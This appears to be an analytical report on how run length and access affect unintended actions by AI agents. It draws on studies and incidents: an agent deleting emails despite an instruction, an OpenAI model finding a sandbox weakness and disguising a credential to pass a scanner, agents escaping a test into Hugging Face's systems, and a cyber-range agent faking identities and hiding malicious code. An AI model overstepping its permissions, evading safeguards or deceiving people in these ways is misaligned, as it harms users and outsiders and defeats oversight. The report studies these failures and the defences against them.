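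Users could form a habit of approving requests unread because they would rarely regret it. A typical Claude Code session has about four user prompts, each followed by 10 actions, for a total of 40. If half of those actions needed approval, the user would face 20 requests per session. If 0.8% of the actions were irreversible, as in the API sample, only one request in 125 would involve an action that couldn't be undone, and most of those would be fine too.

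Many people let agents act without approving each action. Anthropic found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 did so in over 40%. Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so these users had chosen to turn the prompts off.

The increase may reflect growing trust, but it may also reflect the mix of users. The data cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time of the study had averaged at least five a day. These heavy users may have wanted fewer prompts from the start.

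In response to the worry about lost oversight, Anthropic argues that experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch the work, stepping in when something goes wrong. New users, with around 10 sessions, interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, while more experienced users did so in around 9%. The Decoder was less convinced, writing that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". The rate nearly doubled, but about 91% of experienced users' turns still ran without interruption.

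People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%). The next most common reason was that the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Some of the corrections may have prevented damage. But people also interrupted because they already had enough help, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed their minds about the task, none of which involves catching an error. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. The increase in interruptions from 5% to 9% is consistent with active monitoring, but it doesn't show that users interrupt at the right moments.

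A more basic limit of interruption is that it comes after the agent has started to act. It works well against a bad plan that unfolds over 20 minutes of editing, but it would have done little for PocketOS, where a single request deleted the database's storage. Anthropic notes that software suits this kind of supervision unusually well because people can test and compare results before release. In fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it, the change may come more slowly or take another form.

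Agents also stop themselves. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on the most complex tasks it did so more often than people interrupted it. In 12% of its stops it asked for missing credentials or access, and in 11% it asked for approval or confirmation before acting. The agent in Anthropic's incident log should have asked for a credential too, but it searched through configuration files instead. The study didn't count the times an agent should have stopped but carried on, so it can't show how reliable this safeguard is.

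Anthropic argues from these findings against rules that would require a person to approve every action. The company has a commercial interest in that conclusion, because constant prompts make its product tedious to use. The argument is still persuasive for routine steps, because people who get a hundred harmless requests learn to approve them without reading. It is much weaker for the few actions that nobody can undo. Stein suggests requiring human authentication for consequential actions such as large financial transfers, which would keep requests few enough for people to read.

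Claude Code has since made auto mode its default, so new users no longer start by approving each step. The February figures on auto-approval describe habits people formed under an older default.

### Use inside AI companies

AI companies give agents some of their most ambitious work, often with unreleased models. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported in September that the company's systems could carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's researchers use coding agents throughout the day, but people still set priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. Udinmwen puts the heaviest users' bills for coding agents at up to $23,000 a day.

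This work requires wide access, because an agent that runs experiments needs the company's code and computing clusters. Models also start this work early. Opus 4.6, for example, used someone else's GitHub token before its public release. The strongest models may therefore get access to sensitive systems before outsiders have had a chance to find the models' faults.

Outsiders also have limited ways to check how companies use their agents. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive access to the company, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions protected information that could speed up its competitors.

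Anthropic reports that in its internal use of Claude Code, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. The agent probably needed less correction, though staff may also have been watching less closely. At OpenAI, researchers often run several sessions at once, so they can give each agent only part of their attention.

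## Does working longer make unintended actions more likely?

A longer run gives an agent more chances to go wrong. If each step has probability p of being an unintended action, and the steps don't affect one another, the chance of at least one unintended action in n steps is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an agent has a 0.1% chance of taking an unintended action at each step, the chance that it takes at least one is about 5% over 50 steps and 63% over 1,000. Unintended actions would therefore appear in a much larger share of long runs than short ones, even if the agent were as careful at step 900 as at step 9.

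But a 1,000-step run also gets more work done. Splitting the same work into twenty 50-step runs would still give an expected 1,000 × 0.1% = 1 unintended action, and a 63% chance of at least one across all twenty. Length alone raises the rate per run, but not the rate per unit of work.

Longer runs cause more unintended actions per unit of work only if later steps are riskier than early ones. This could happen if people check less often, or if the agent builds on its own early errors, picks up credentials as it goes, loses instructions as its context grows, or keeps trying after failures that should have stopped it. The experimental evidence is strongest for lost instructions and persistence after failure. The evidence on credentials consists of little more than individual cases.

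### Where the formula fails

An agent's steps aren't independent. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a study of how errors enter long runs, attributes most of the special difficulties of long tasks to each decision carrying state and consequences into later steps. As a result, the formula's estimate can be too high or too low.

Suppose that 1% of runs begin with a misreading of the task, that 10% of the steps in those runs are unintended actions, and that the other 99% of runs have none. The average is still 0.1% per step, and the expected number in a 1,000-step run is still one. But only about 1% of runs contain any unintended actions, rather than the 63% predicted by the formula, and each of those runs contains about 100. In this case, a long run is hardly more likely than a short one to contain an unintended action, but if it does, it will contain many more.

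Suppose that at every step the agent has a probability p = 0.1% of acquiring a false belief, such as that a live database is a test copy. The belief lasts until a person next checks the work, and the person always catches it. In a run of n steps, the expected number of steps taken under a false belief is the sum of 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ for k from 1 to n, which is roughly pn²/2 when pn is small. Twenty runs of 50 steps, with a check after each run, give about 25 such steps in total. One run of 1,000 steps with no check until the end gives about 370.

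The agent in this example becomes no more error-prone as it works. The fifteenfold difference comes entirely from how long each false belief survives, so the distance between useful checks matters more than the length of the run. (Real reviewers are much worse than the perfect one assumed here, as Anthropic's experiment with planted commands showed.)

### Goal drift and inherited errors

Goal drift is an agent's tendency to move away from its assigned goal over a run. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025, *Technical Report*) measured it with a simulated investment fund. The agent received a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. It then read news stories and emails that encouraged a competing goal, such as profit, but contained no order to switch. The drift score is the drop in the share of the budget invested in line with the assigned goal, compared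 with a run without this pressure. If the share is 80% without the pressure and 60% with it, the score is 0.2.

All four models drifted over 30 simulated quarters, with each result averaged over 20 random variations. When the researchers stated the profit goal plainly, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. More emphatic instructions helped a great deal, and the best agent, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write). The researchers also varied how long the agent pursued the competing goal as a means to its real one. The longer this phase lasted, the worse the agent did at switching back.

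Newer models drift much less. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the pressure test and found almost no drift over 30 steps in the 2025 models, though the older GPT-4o-mini did drift.

The same researchers then had newer models take over a run in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted. Several continued to drift, including Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini returned to the assigned goal. In another version of the test, GPT-4o-mini spent either 16 or 32 steps on a temporary goal, and another 10 failing to switch back, before a newer model took over. Two models consistently recovered within ten steps after the 16-step phase, but only GPT-5.1 did after the 32-step phase. Most of the others recognised the correct goal and invested new money accordingly, but didn't sell the holdings left over from the temporary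 goal.

That is fairly direct evidence that agents build on earlier errors, and that a longer history of errors is harder to recover from. This matters most when a strong model picks up a weaker one's work, which can happen when several agents share a job. A strong agent working alone is less affected because it rarely drifts, so it rarely has earlier errors to build on.

*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether coding agents would keep following a standing rule over 12 consecutive requests while comments in the code argued against it. In one setting, the rule was to prioritise speed over repeated security checks. GPT-5 mini followed the rule at first but was breaking it in all ten runs by the ninth request, while Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 seldom broke it.

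GPT-5 mini had also read more arguments against the rule by the ninth request, so growing pressure may explain the rise better than length does. Without the comments, violations still increased for two of the three models in one setting, but a second scoring method suggested that these were slips rather than deliberate choices. The agents were also much more likely to break a rule to protect security or privacy than to break a rule that protected either, so many of the violations were unsanctioned but arguably harmless.

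Reliability studies also find that agents have more trouble with longer tasks, but they measure task failure rather than unintended actions. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026), which covers more than 3,100 runs, reports that early planning errors spread through later actions and that the mix of failures changes as tasks grow longer. METR's curves show success rates falling on longer tasks, but that doesn't necessarily mean unintended actions become more common, because an agent can fail by giving up without doing anything unwanted.

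### Are long failures systematic or incoherent?

An agent that goes wrong over a long task might pursue the same wrong aim on every attempt, or it might do something different and senseless each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separated the two by giving a model the same task at least 30 times and splitting its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the right one, and variance is how widely its results scatter around that average. The researchers use "error-incoherence" for the share of the model's error that comes from variance. It ranges from 0, where the model makes the same mistake every time, to 1, where its mistakes have no consistent direction.

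Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on multiple-choice and safety questions, and some of the models on SWE-bench, where agents repair real software. Incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning and the number of actions. Harder tasks take longer, so difficulty could have explained this rise. To check, the researchers also compared attempts at the same task. Attempts with more actions than the median were more incoherent than shorter ones, although the two groups scored about the same.

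Incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, which is different from its failure rate. If a model's total error falls from 20 to 10 and its variance falls from 8 to 6, it has improved on both counts, but its incoherence has risen from 40% to 60%. The errors in the study were wrong answers and failed software tests, so the results are evidence about the kind of failure to expect from long work, not about how often an agent will delete the wrong folder.

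If the pattern does carry over to harmful actions, long runs should produce accidents more often than sustained pursuit of a harmful goal. That would be only partly reassuring. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging the answers from several attempts reduced the variance in proportion to the number of attempts, but an agent acting on a real system usually can't go back and try again, and actions such as deletions can't be averaged.

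### The OpenClaw inbox deletion

A model's context is the text it receives at each step, including its instructions, earlier messages and tool results, and its length is limited. When a long run approaches the limit, most harnesses have a model summarise the work so far, then replace the original text with the summary. This is called compaction. The agent loses any information missing from the summary unless it can find it elsewhere.

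The best-known suspected case happened in February 2026 to Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta. Yue used OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs commands on its user's computer, to sort email. Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's posts and describes the screenshots. Yue asked the agent to suggest what to archive or delete and added, "don't action until I tell you to." It began deleting emails anyway. Yue sent four messages between 6:00 and 6:03 pm, first asking what it was doing and then telling it to stop, but it carried on. Yue couldn't stop it by phone and had to run to the computer.

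According to Yue, the inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which lost the instruction. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that the same arrangement had worked for weeks on a small test inbox before the agent deleted hundreds of emails from the real one. This fits her explanation, but she had also tried to remove every line telling the agent to be proactive, and afterwards wondered whether she had missed one.

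The posts don't include the summary, which would show whether the instruction was missing. The agent later wrote that it had broken the instruction, but this proves little because Yue had already complained that it had. Fortune (2026) and the OECD's AI incident database entry, *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), add no independent evidence about the cause.

Compaction also can't explain the whole incident, because the messages telling the agent to stop arrived while it was deleting, after the supposed loss. Either the harness didn't pass them to the model in time, or the model received them and continued. Both would be faults separate from compaction.

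Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, recreated the situation with a different inbox and the model gpt-oss-120b. They gave their agent the same kind of instruction and, after compaction, sent it a message such as "continue". The agent made no unapproved deletions before compaction in any of 100 sessions, but made them after compaction in 30. The summary left out the instruction in 75 sessions, and the agent made unapproved deletions in 28 of those (37%), compared with 2 of the 25 sessions where the summary kept it (8%).

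The 100 sessions were not fully independent, because they came from 20 random starting points, each with five wordings of the follow-up message. The experiment still makes Yue's diagnosis quite believable, because restating the instruction after compaction cut the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. Some deletions may have remained because a summary can also change the task. In one session, the summary turned a request for suggestions into a plan to delete promotional mail.

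### How often compaction loses instructions

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) isolated the effect of a missing rule by testing seven models on nine rules, such as a ban on emailing people outside the company. No model broke a rule while it was in the context. After one compaction, the models broke the rule in 30% of episodes, compared with 47% when they had never received it. Violations rose most for rules specific to one organisation, from 0% to 50%. They rose by only six percentage points for rules that a model's safety training already supports, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number.

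With one model, GLM-5.1, Chen also edited the summary by hand. The violation rate was 60% when the summary lacked the rule and zero when Chen put it back. There were also no violations when Chen left a long context uncompacted, so in this test the deletion of the rule caused the violations, rather than the length of the context.

In *The Missing Boundary*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern with five models, although their agents always had a permitted way to finish the task. The agents never broke the rules when the summaries kept them, but did so in 87% of runs when the summaries left them out. The researchers removed the rules on purpose, so the 87% does not show how often summaries lose rules on their own.

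Estimates of how often summarising loses instructions vary widely. The summarising methods that Wang and colleagues tested kept 17% of instructions on average. Most of the models were small, and the researchers had inserted unrelated instructions into long conversations, which probably made the instructions easy to drop. On one set of agent transcripts, methods that kept about 90% of instructions at 10,000 tokens kept fewer as the text grew towards 100,000.

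Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) found in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* that compaction summaries kept 81% of the 269 instructions in 44 real coding sessions. The summaries dropped 37% of the instructions about what the agent should not do or touch, but only 6% of those about what to build. Summaries are meant to let the agent continue its work, which it can do without knowing what is prohibited.

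Agents can also lose more rules over successive summaries, because each new summary draws on the last one. Salle and colleagues gave agents a programming task with three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary omitted 0.9 rules, the tenth 1.9 and the thirtieth 2.7. Some of this rise may come from a changing mix of models. GPT-5.3-Codex summarized often and omitted an average of 2.7 rules per summary, while Claude Opus 4.6 omitted only 0.5, so the models that omitted the most rules probably produced many of the later summaries. The gap between the two also suggests that newer models may lose fewer rules, though the researchers couldn't say whether better summaries were the reason.

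In the same experiment, compaction probably doesn't explain all the cheating, because the agents that cheated began before the first compaction, when all three rules were still in their context. Salle and colleagues suggest that cheating might even cause rules to be left out of the summaries, since a model already breaking a rule may be less likely to restate it.

Some models also fail to follow instructions that are still in the context. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) reports 4,416 trials with 12 models. Mistral Large 3 followed a ban on bullet points in 73% of trials at the fifth exchange and 33% at the sixteenth, but always included a required incident number. The amount of text, not the number of exchanges, predicted failures. Gemma 4 31B was almost unaffected. The study shows that models can stop following prohibitions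 while still meeting requirements, but all the rules it tested were about formatting, and a model might follow a ban on deleting data more reliably.

Compaction may also affect whether an agent stops when it should. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) compares the next actions that models choose after reading either a summary or the full history. When the right action was to end the run, models continued more often if they had read the summary.

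Much of this loss looks preventable. When Chen put the rule in the system message, which holds standing instructions that the harness keeps intact, compaction caused no extra violations. Wang and colleagues stored instructions separately from the summary and kept over 90% of them. Yue's instruction was in an ordinary chat message, where a rule is most likely to be lost.

### OpenAI's long-running model

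OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) gives the most detailed account of persistence in real use. It describes an internal model that was trained to work alone for very long periods and had earlier disproved a famous conjecture in geometry. In one test, the model found a real improvement in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible.

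The model had instructions to post its results only to the company's Slack, but it followed the contest's instructions, which ask for a public submission on GitHub. When a sandbox blocked the submission, the model spent an hour looking for a weakness in the sandbox, found one and posted the result. Earlier models had given up on the public submission when the sandbox blocked it.

OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cite it.

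In a second case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem it was working on. When a security scanner blocked the attempt, the model disguised a credential to get past the scanner and wrote to the user that this was the purpose. OpenAI concludes that a monitor has to judge the run as a whole.

OpenAI blames persistence for these failures, and the comparison with earlier models partly supports this. But the new model was presumably also more skilled, and a less skilled one might have searched for an hour and found nothing. OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs, but it doesn't say whether this model forgot the Slack instruction or remembered it and followed the contest's rules instead. The first problem would call for better memory, and the second for a clearer sense of whose instructions come first. Either way,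 the failure doesn't look much like the incoherent kind, since the model pursued one aim steadily for an hour.

OpenAI paused access to the model, turned the incidents into new tests, and trained the model to retain instructions over long runs. It also added a monitor that follows the whole run and can pause it and alert the user. When staff replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and the company judged everything still missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the next several weeks.

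One of the missed cases shows how an agent might gather access over a run. The model noticed that a resource it had been using was gone and, without a good reason, began logging in to the same user's other machines. It also tried other employees' machines but couldn't get in. An agent that has worked for longer has seen more files and systems, so it has had more chances to find a way into something else, as the PocketOS agent did when it came across a token. These cases show that an agent can gain access during a run, but not how much more it can typically reach at step 1,000 than at step 50.

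OpenAI didn't publish an incident rate, or the number of incidents and the total runs, hours or actions needed to calculate one. The model may have overstepped more often per hour than its predecessors, or it may have worked for many more hours. The quiet weeks after the restart are hard to interpret for the same reason, especially as access was still limited.

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s maths-cracking AI kept escaping its sandbox, so it pulled the plug* reports that the policy analyst Nathan Calvin welcomed the disclosure but thought its calm tone was out of place because the model had posted confidential code publicly.

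### Persistence and human checks

*Don't Leave the Task Unfinished* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) varied persistence while keeping the model the same. None of its three tasks could be completed within the written rules, but the agent could always stop and report the problem. In one task, the agent had to shrink a store of records below a size limit, which it could do only by deleting records under a legal hold. In the persistent condition, the harness instructed the agent not to leave the task unfinished and sent it back to work up to six times when it tried to stop.

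Across four models, the number of runs with violations doubled from 56 of 192 (29%) to 112 of 192 (58%). The one commercial model's violation rate rose from 0% to 27%.

This increase could have happened without the agents becoming less careful as they went on. In the persistent condition, an agent that kept to the rules had to decline again after every reminder. If each of six reminders carried the same 8.4% chance of a violation, the formula for independent steps would predict the whole increase. Long runs are usually defended on the grounds that they get more work done, but here the agent had already done everything it was allowed to do, so the extra attempts added risk and no legitimate work.

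The researchers also varied the user's behaviour while keeping the persistence prompts on. For the three open-weights models (models that anyone can download), the violation rate was 69% with no user present, 65% with a user who gave replies like "just handle it", and 54% on average across three kinds of user who asked no questions. With a user who kept asking whether the agent was confident in its last action, and why, the rate fell to 42%, close to the 39% without the persistence prompts.

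The user who asked questions never mentioned the rule, so the benefit came from making the agent account for what it had done. The users were scripts, and a real person might tire of asking. But the result suggests that even frequent checks can do very little, which fits the poor record of approval prompts.

Lee and colleagues also tested agents without a questioning user, instead telling them to keep notes on what they were doing and the basis for each decision. Across the three models tested this way, violations fell from 51% to 35%, compared with 25% when a user asked questions. One model, gpt-oss-20b, wrote the notes in all 48 of its runs but broke the rules exactly as often as before.

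## Does wider access make unintended actions more frequent?

Wider access can make each wrong command more damaging, but it is less clear whether it also makes agents go wrong more often. The model may make the same errors everywhere, with access affecting only how much damage they do. Wider access may instead create more opportunities and temptations to go wrong, since an agent can misuse a credential only if it finds one. Narrow access could also make unintended actions more frequent, because an agent that can't reach something its task requires may look for a way around the restriction.

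The PocketOS deletion involved both a block (the credential mismatch) and a temptation (the stray token), and one case can't show which mattered more. Across many runs, wider access could mean fewer blocks but more temptations, and the two effects could partly cancel. Suppose agents with narrow access hit a block in 200 of every 1,000 runs and try to get round it in 20 of them. With wide access, they hit a block in only 20 runs and try to get round it in two, but a credential they shouldn't use is within reach in 50 runs, and they use it in ten. Unsanctioned attempts would fall from 20 to 12, although each of the ten that used the credential could do far more damage.

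An experiment could separate these effects by giving the same model the same task many times, under the same written rules, and changing only what it can access. If access affects only how much damage unsanctioned actions do, the rate of attempts should stay the same as access widens. The rate should rise if the main effect of wider access is to create more opportunities for such actions, and fall if the main effect is to remove blocks that the model would otherwise try to get around.

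The researchers would have to count failed attempts as well as successful ones. Otherwise narrow access would look safer even if agents attempted the same actions, because an agent that can't reach a database can't delete it. The task would also have to be possible at every level of access, or the experiment would partly measure how agents respond to impossible tasks. The available studies each meet some of these conditions.

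### The same tasks with fewer permissions

*Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to this design. It tested 12 pairings of a model and a harness on the same 89 programming tasks, three times at each of three permission levels, for 9,612 scored runs. At the open level, the agent had full administrator rights, an unrestricted network connection and a writable file system. The middle level removed only the administrator rights. The strictest level also limited the network to a list of approved addresses and made most of the file system read-only. Nobody told the agents about the limits, so they discovered each one only when something failed.

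Under the strictest level, every pairing's success rate fell, by between 7 and 18 percentage points, and its average cost per task rose by between 16% and 167%. Grok 4.5 had the smallest drop in success rate but by far the largest rise in cost. The additional failures came mostly from runs that ran out of time or finished with a wrong solution, rather than from runs that stopped early.

Blocked agents often keep working, and some try another route. Unsanctioned workarounds would come from this behaviour, but the researchers measured success and cost, not overstepping. Another route can also be legitimate, as when an agent that can't write to a system folder saves its file in the permitted workspace instead. The best place to look for overstepping would be the seven tasks that the strictest level made impossible, because an agent could complete them only by bypassing the restrictions.

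*From Denial to Detour* (Lian, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) counted workarounds in 43 simulated scenarios in which an agent's first tool call failed. The study varied whether the agent had a second tool that could achieve the same result. Without that tool the result was impossible by design, so no model achieved it. When nine low-cost models had the tool but no hint to use it, they worked around the failure in 3% to 30% of runs after an explicit policy refusal, and in 17% to 67% after a technical fault, when doing so was legitimate.

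Wider access therefore made it possible for agents to complete violations, and some models often did. Agents without a second tool completed none, but that doesn't show they were less inclined to try.

Every model was more likely to stop when the message said that policy forbade the action than when it reported a fault. When the message gave no reason, the models behaved much as they did after a fault, with rates within nine percentage points. Agents may therefore attempt more workarounds when a block is unexplained, as in Davidovich and colleagues' experiment, than when the message makes clear that the action was refused. A company that narrows an agent's access could reduce this effect by writing clear error messages.

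### More power than the task requires

An agent may use broad access simply because it is available. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Lower Privileges Suffice* with 544 simulated scenarios. Each scenario offered six tools that could each do the job, three narrow and three more powerful. To answer a question about a calendar, for example, an agent might use a tool that reads only the calendar or one that can also open the user's email and files.

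Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 used a powerful tool while they still had a narrow one they hadn't tried in fewer than 10% of scenarios. The rate exceeded 30% for six of the eleven models and reached 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open-weights model. Most models were especially prone to choose tools that gave them administrator powers or skipped a safety check, and least likely to choose tools that affected more users or systems than necessary.

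The narrow tools were set up to fail with temporary errors, such as a lost connection. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool at the outset in only 5 of the 544 scenarios (0.9%), in another 13 after trying one narrow tool, and in 35 more after trying two, so 48 of its 53 needless escalations followed a failure. The powerful tools were available from the start, but GPT-5.2 rarely used them until a narrow tool had failed. This suggests that neither the temptation of a powerful tool nor the obstruction of a failed one explains the pattern alone.

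The agents had permission to use all six tools, so these escalations were unnecessary but not unauthorised. Yang and colleagues offered both kinds of tool in every scenario, so they didn't measure how agents behave without the powerful ones. Removing those tools would have made this kind of escalation impossible without taking away anything the task required, although some agents might then have given up or looked for another way to do the task. Written instructions to prefer narrow tools had only a limited effect once tools began to fail. Further training aimed at this behaviour worked much better.

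In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) tested three coding agents, with their permission prompts turned off, on small software projects that contained temptations such as a destructive shortcut or a service they weren't supposed to use. In some runs, a gate between the agent and a simulated service blocked and recorded forbidden requests. Agents made such requests in 5 of 90 steps behind the gate (5.6%), all of them by OpenCode running a DeepSeek model. Without the gate, forbidden requests reached the service in 7 of 45 runs (15.6%).

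The gap is only weak evidence that the gate deterred the agents. With so few cases, chance could have produced it, and an error in Dhuri's script changed the instructions along with the gate. Every run without the gate included a neutral text file in place of a rules file, while the runs with it had either the rules file or no file at all.

In the same experiment, OpenCode found an access token in the project and used it in all five runs without the rules file. With the file, that token never reached the service, though in one run the gate stopped the agent from using a more powerful token. Five runs per condition are far too few to establish how much the rules helped, but the runs without them do show that an agent may treat a credential it finds as one it is allowed to use.

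### Blocked and open internet at OpenAI

OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face intrusion supports the idea that missing access can lead models to overstep. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated test and entered Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI reviewed records from the models' training and found that the models had increasingly probed and exploited their surroundings. They did this especially often when expected tools or internet access were missing or not working.

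Two training runs from May 2026 show how access could affect unintended actions. In one, an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet using documents stored online, but had no internet access. After a long search for a solution, it tried and failed to reach the internet through an internal OpenAI service. In the other, an agent with controlled internet access couldn't find a scientific data file that its task required. It continued the search using someone else's login token, which was already exposed online.

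The agent with open internet access still overstepped, and the access gave it a different way to do so, one that reached outsiders. Both agents needed a file they couldn't get by permitted means, so the missing file may have mattered more than whether the internet was open. The general finding can't settle the question on its own, because tasks with broken tools are often also harder or impossible, and OpenAI didn't run the same tasks with everything working to see how much of the probing disappeared.

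The evidence suggests that an obstacle gives an agent a reason to look for another route, and that wide access makes one easy to find. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, how often GPT-5.2 overstepped depended on whether its tools worked, which counts against the idea that access affects only how much damage agents do.

### The AI Security Institute's incident

In late July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent has to break in and retrieve hidden data. It tested seven models over 122 runs. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, including some directed at real people, in 10 of those runs.

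AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools and work as a capable human attacker would. It had also turned off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous hacking, to measure the models' full abilities. The sandbox kept the agents away from AISI's other systems, and no agent tried to break out of it.

In the most serious case, an agent running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It created fake identities to vouch for the code, and when someone publicly challenged the code, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The agent appeared to believe, mistakenly, that the project was connected to its task, according to a diagram from AISI's technical report reproduced in Willison (2026). Like the PocketOS deletion, this was probably both a mistake and an unsanctioned action.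 A human maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

The agents had permission to attack only the simulated networks. OpenAI, one of whose models took part, writes that the prompt named the networks in scope and several systems out of scope, but didn't explain how the agents were allowed to use the internet. The agents therefore had to infer which uses were authorised, though permission to download tools would not have implied permission to deceive strangers.

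AISI's figures divide as follows. The last two columns for the five other models, and the nine runs for Mythos 5, follow by subtraction.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (20.9%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (2.9%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| All seven | 122 | 10 (8.2%) | 19 |

The overall rate of 8.2% depends on this mix of models. If AISI had used Mythos 5 for every run and it had behaved the same way, the rate would have been about 21%.

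A sample of 122 runs also leaves considerable uncertainty. One standard way to express it, the Wilson interval, uses the observed rate p, the number of runs n, and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With 10 runs out of 122, this gives an interval from about 4.5% to 14.4%. That interval is too narrow because the formula assumes that runs don't affect each other. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing accounts and material it had created. Later agents found and used them. AISI describes the 19 actions as a few connected behaviours, most of them from one sustained line of activity.

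Ten linked runs carry less information than ten separate ones. If the 122 runs carried only as much information as 61 independent ones, the same 8.2% rate would have a confidence interval from about 3.6% to 17.8%. The 61 is only an illustration, since nobody knows how many of the later agents would have overstepped without the material they found.

The reuse also suggests that wider access could make unintended actions more frequent in a way that tests of isolated runs would miss. An agent on the open internet can leave something behind that makes it easier for a later agent to overstep. Cutting off internet access would remove that channel, but agents that share an internal system may find another.

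### What the incident shows about access

Willison was surprised that AISI had no network sandboxing and thought that, without it and with the filters off, the attacks on real targets were "entirely unsurprising". These attacks required open access, because an agent that can't reach GitHub can't deceive anyone there. But AISI did no comparison runs without internet access, so its data can't show whether open access made agents more inclined to overstep or only determined whom they could affect.

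Without internet access, AISI's agents might have stayed within the range or tried to break out. OpenAI's agents did break out that same month, from a test that was supposed to be isolated. AISI's agents had an open connection and did not tamper with the sandbox, as one would expect if a lack of internet access leads agents to try to escape. But the comparison is suggestive at best, because the two organisations used different tests and partly different models.

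The data are more informative about differences between models than about access. All seven models had open internet access, but Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the ten runs with unsanctioned actions. If the runs had been independent, chance would produce a gap as large as the one between Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol only about 2% of the time. The reuse of accounts weakens that calculation, because one Mythos 5 run may have led to several others. The 44 clean runs also don't prove that the other five models are safe. Even if all 44 had been independent runs of a single model, a true rate of up to about 8% would be compatible with seeing no unsanctioned actions.

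The ranking of models may not carry over to other settings either. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports results from other AISI cyber tests, in which cheating meant taking shortcuts or breaking the rules. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 12.6% of runs in those tests, and Claude Mythos Preview, a different version of Anthropic's model, in only 7.8%. A model's behaviour seems to depend on the situations in the test as well as on its general tendencies.

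The July test also had faulty prompts in some runs, which led the agent to believe, wrongly, that it could solve the challenge only by going beyond the intended scope. The agent could see no legitimate route, so its situation resembled a block even though the internet was open. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks push models towards transgressive solutions, but it also found unsanctioned actions in runs where the agent had the instructions it needed. The faulty prompts therefore can't explain all of the unsanctioned actions. If some models received more faulty prompts than others, that could explain part of the difference between Mythos 5 and the rest.

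AISI observed a small number of events under unusual conditions and can't say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. It also isn't certain when the agents understood that they were dealing with the real world, or how far they thought they were still in a fictional exercise. Believing that a maintainer is part of a simulation is a serious mistake, but it is different from knowingly deceiving a person. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, notes that the technical report lists five possible contributing factors, including the disabled filters and the lack of explicit rules about the internet.

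When AISI published its account, it said it intended to work with METR on an independent review, whose scope the two were still deciding. It was also auditing its past evaluations for similar behaviour it might have missed. That audit could help show whether access affects how often unintended actions occur, because AISI says it already used finer network controls in all its other evaluations. A comparison with those evaluations would still mix different tasks, but it would include agents with less freedom to reach outsiders.

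AISI has since decided that internet access must be justified for each evaluation. That is sensible whether or not access changes how often agents try to overstep, since the unsanctioned actions failed largely because individual people were careful, and AISI says the margin was narrow in several cases.

### Wide access in Agents of Chaos

In *Agents of Chaos*, twenty researchers spent two weeks probing agents that had live email, a shell and lasting memory. These agents had even freer use of their own machines. They could run any shell command and rewrite the files that held their own instructions, and some had administrator rights. Four agents used Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. They ran on OpenClaw, whose security guidance warns against letting several people use the same agent, but the researchers deliberately did so.

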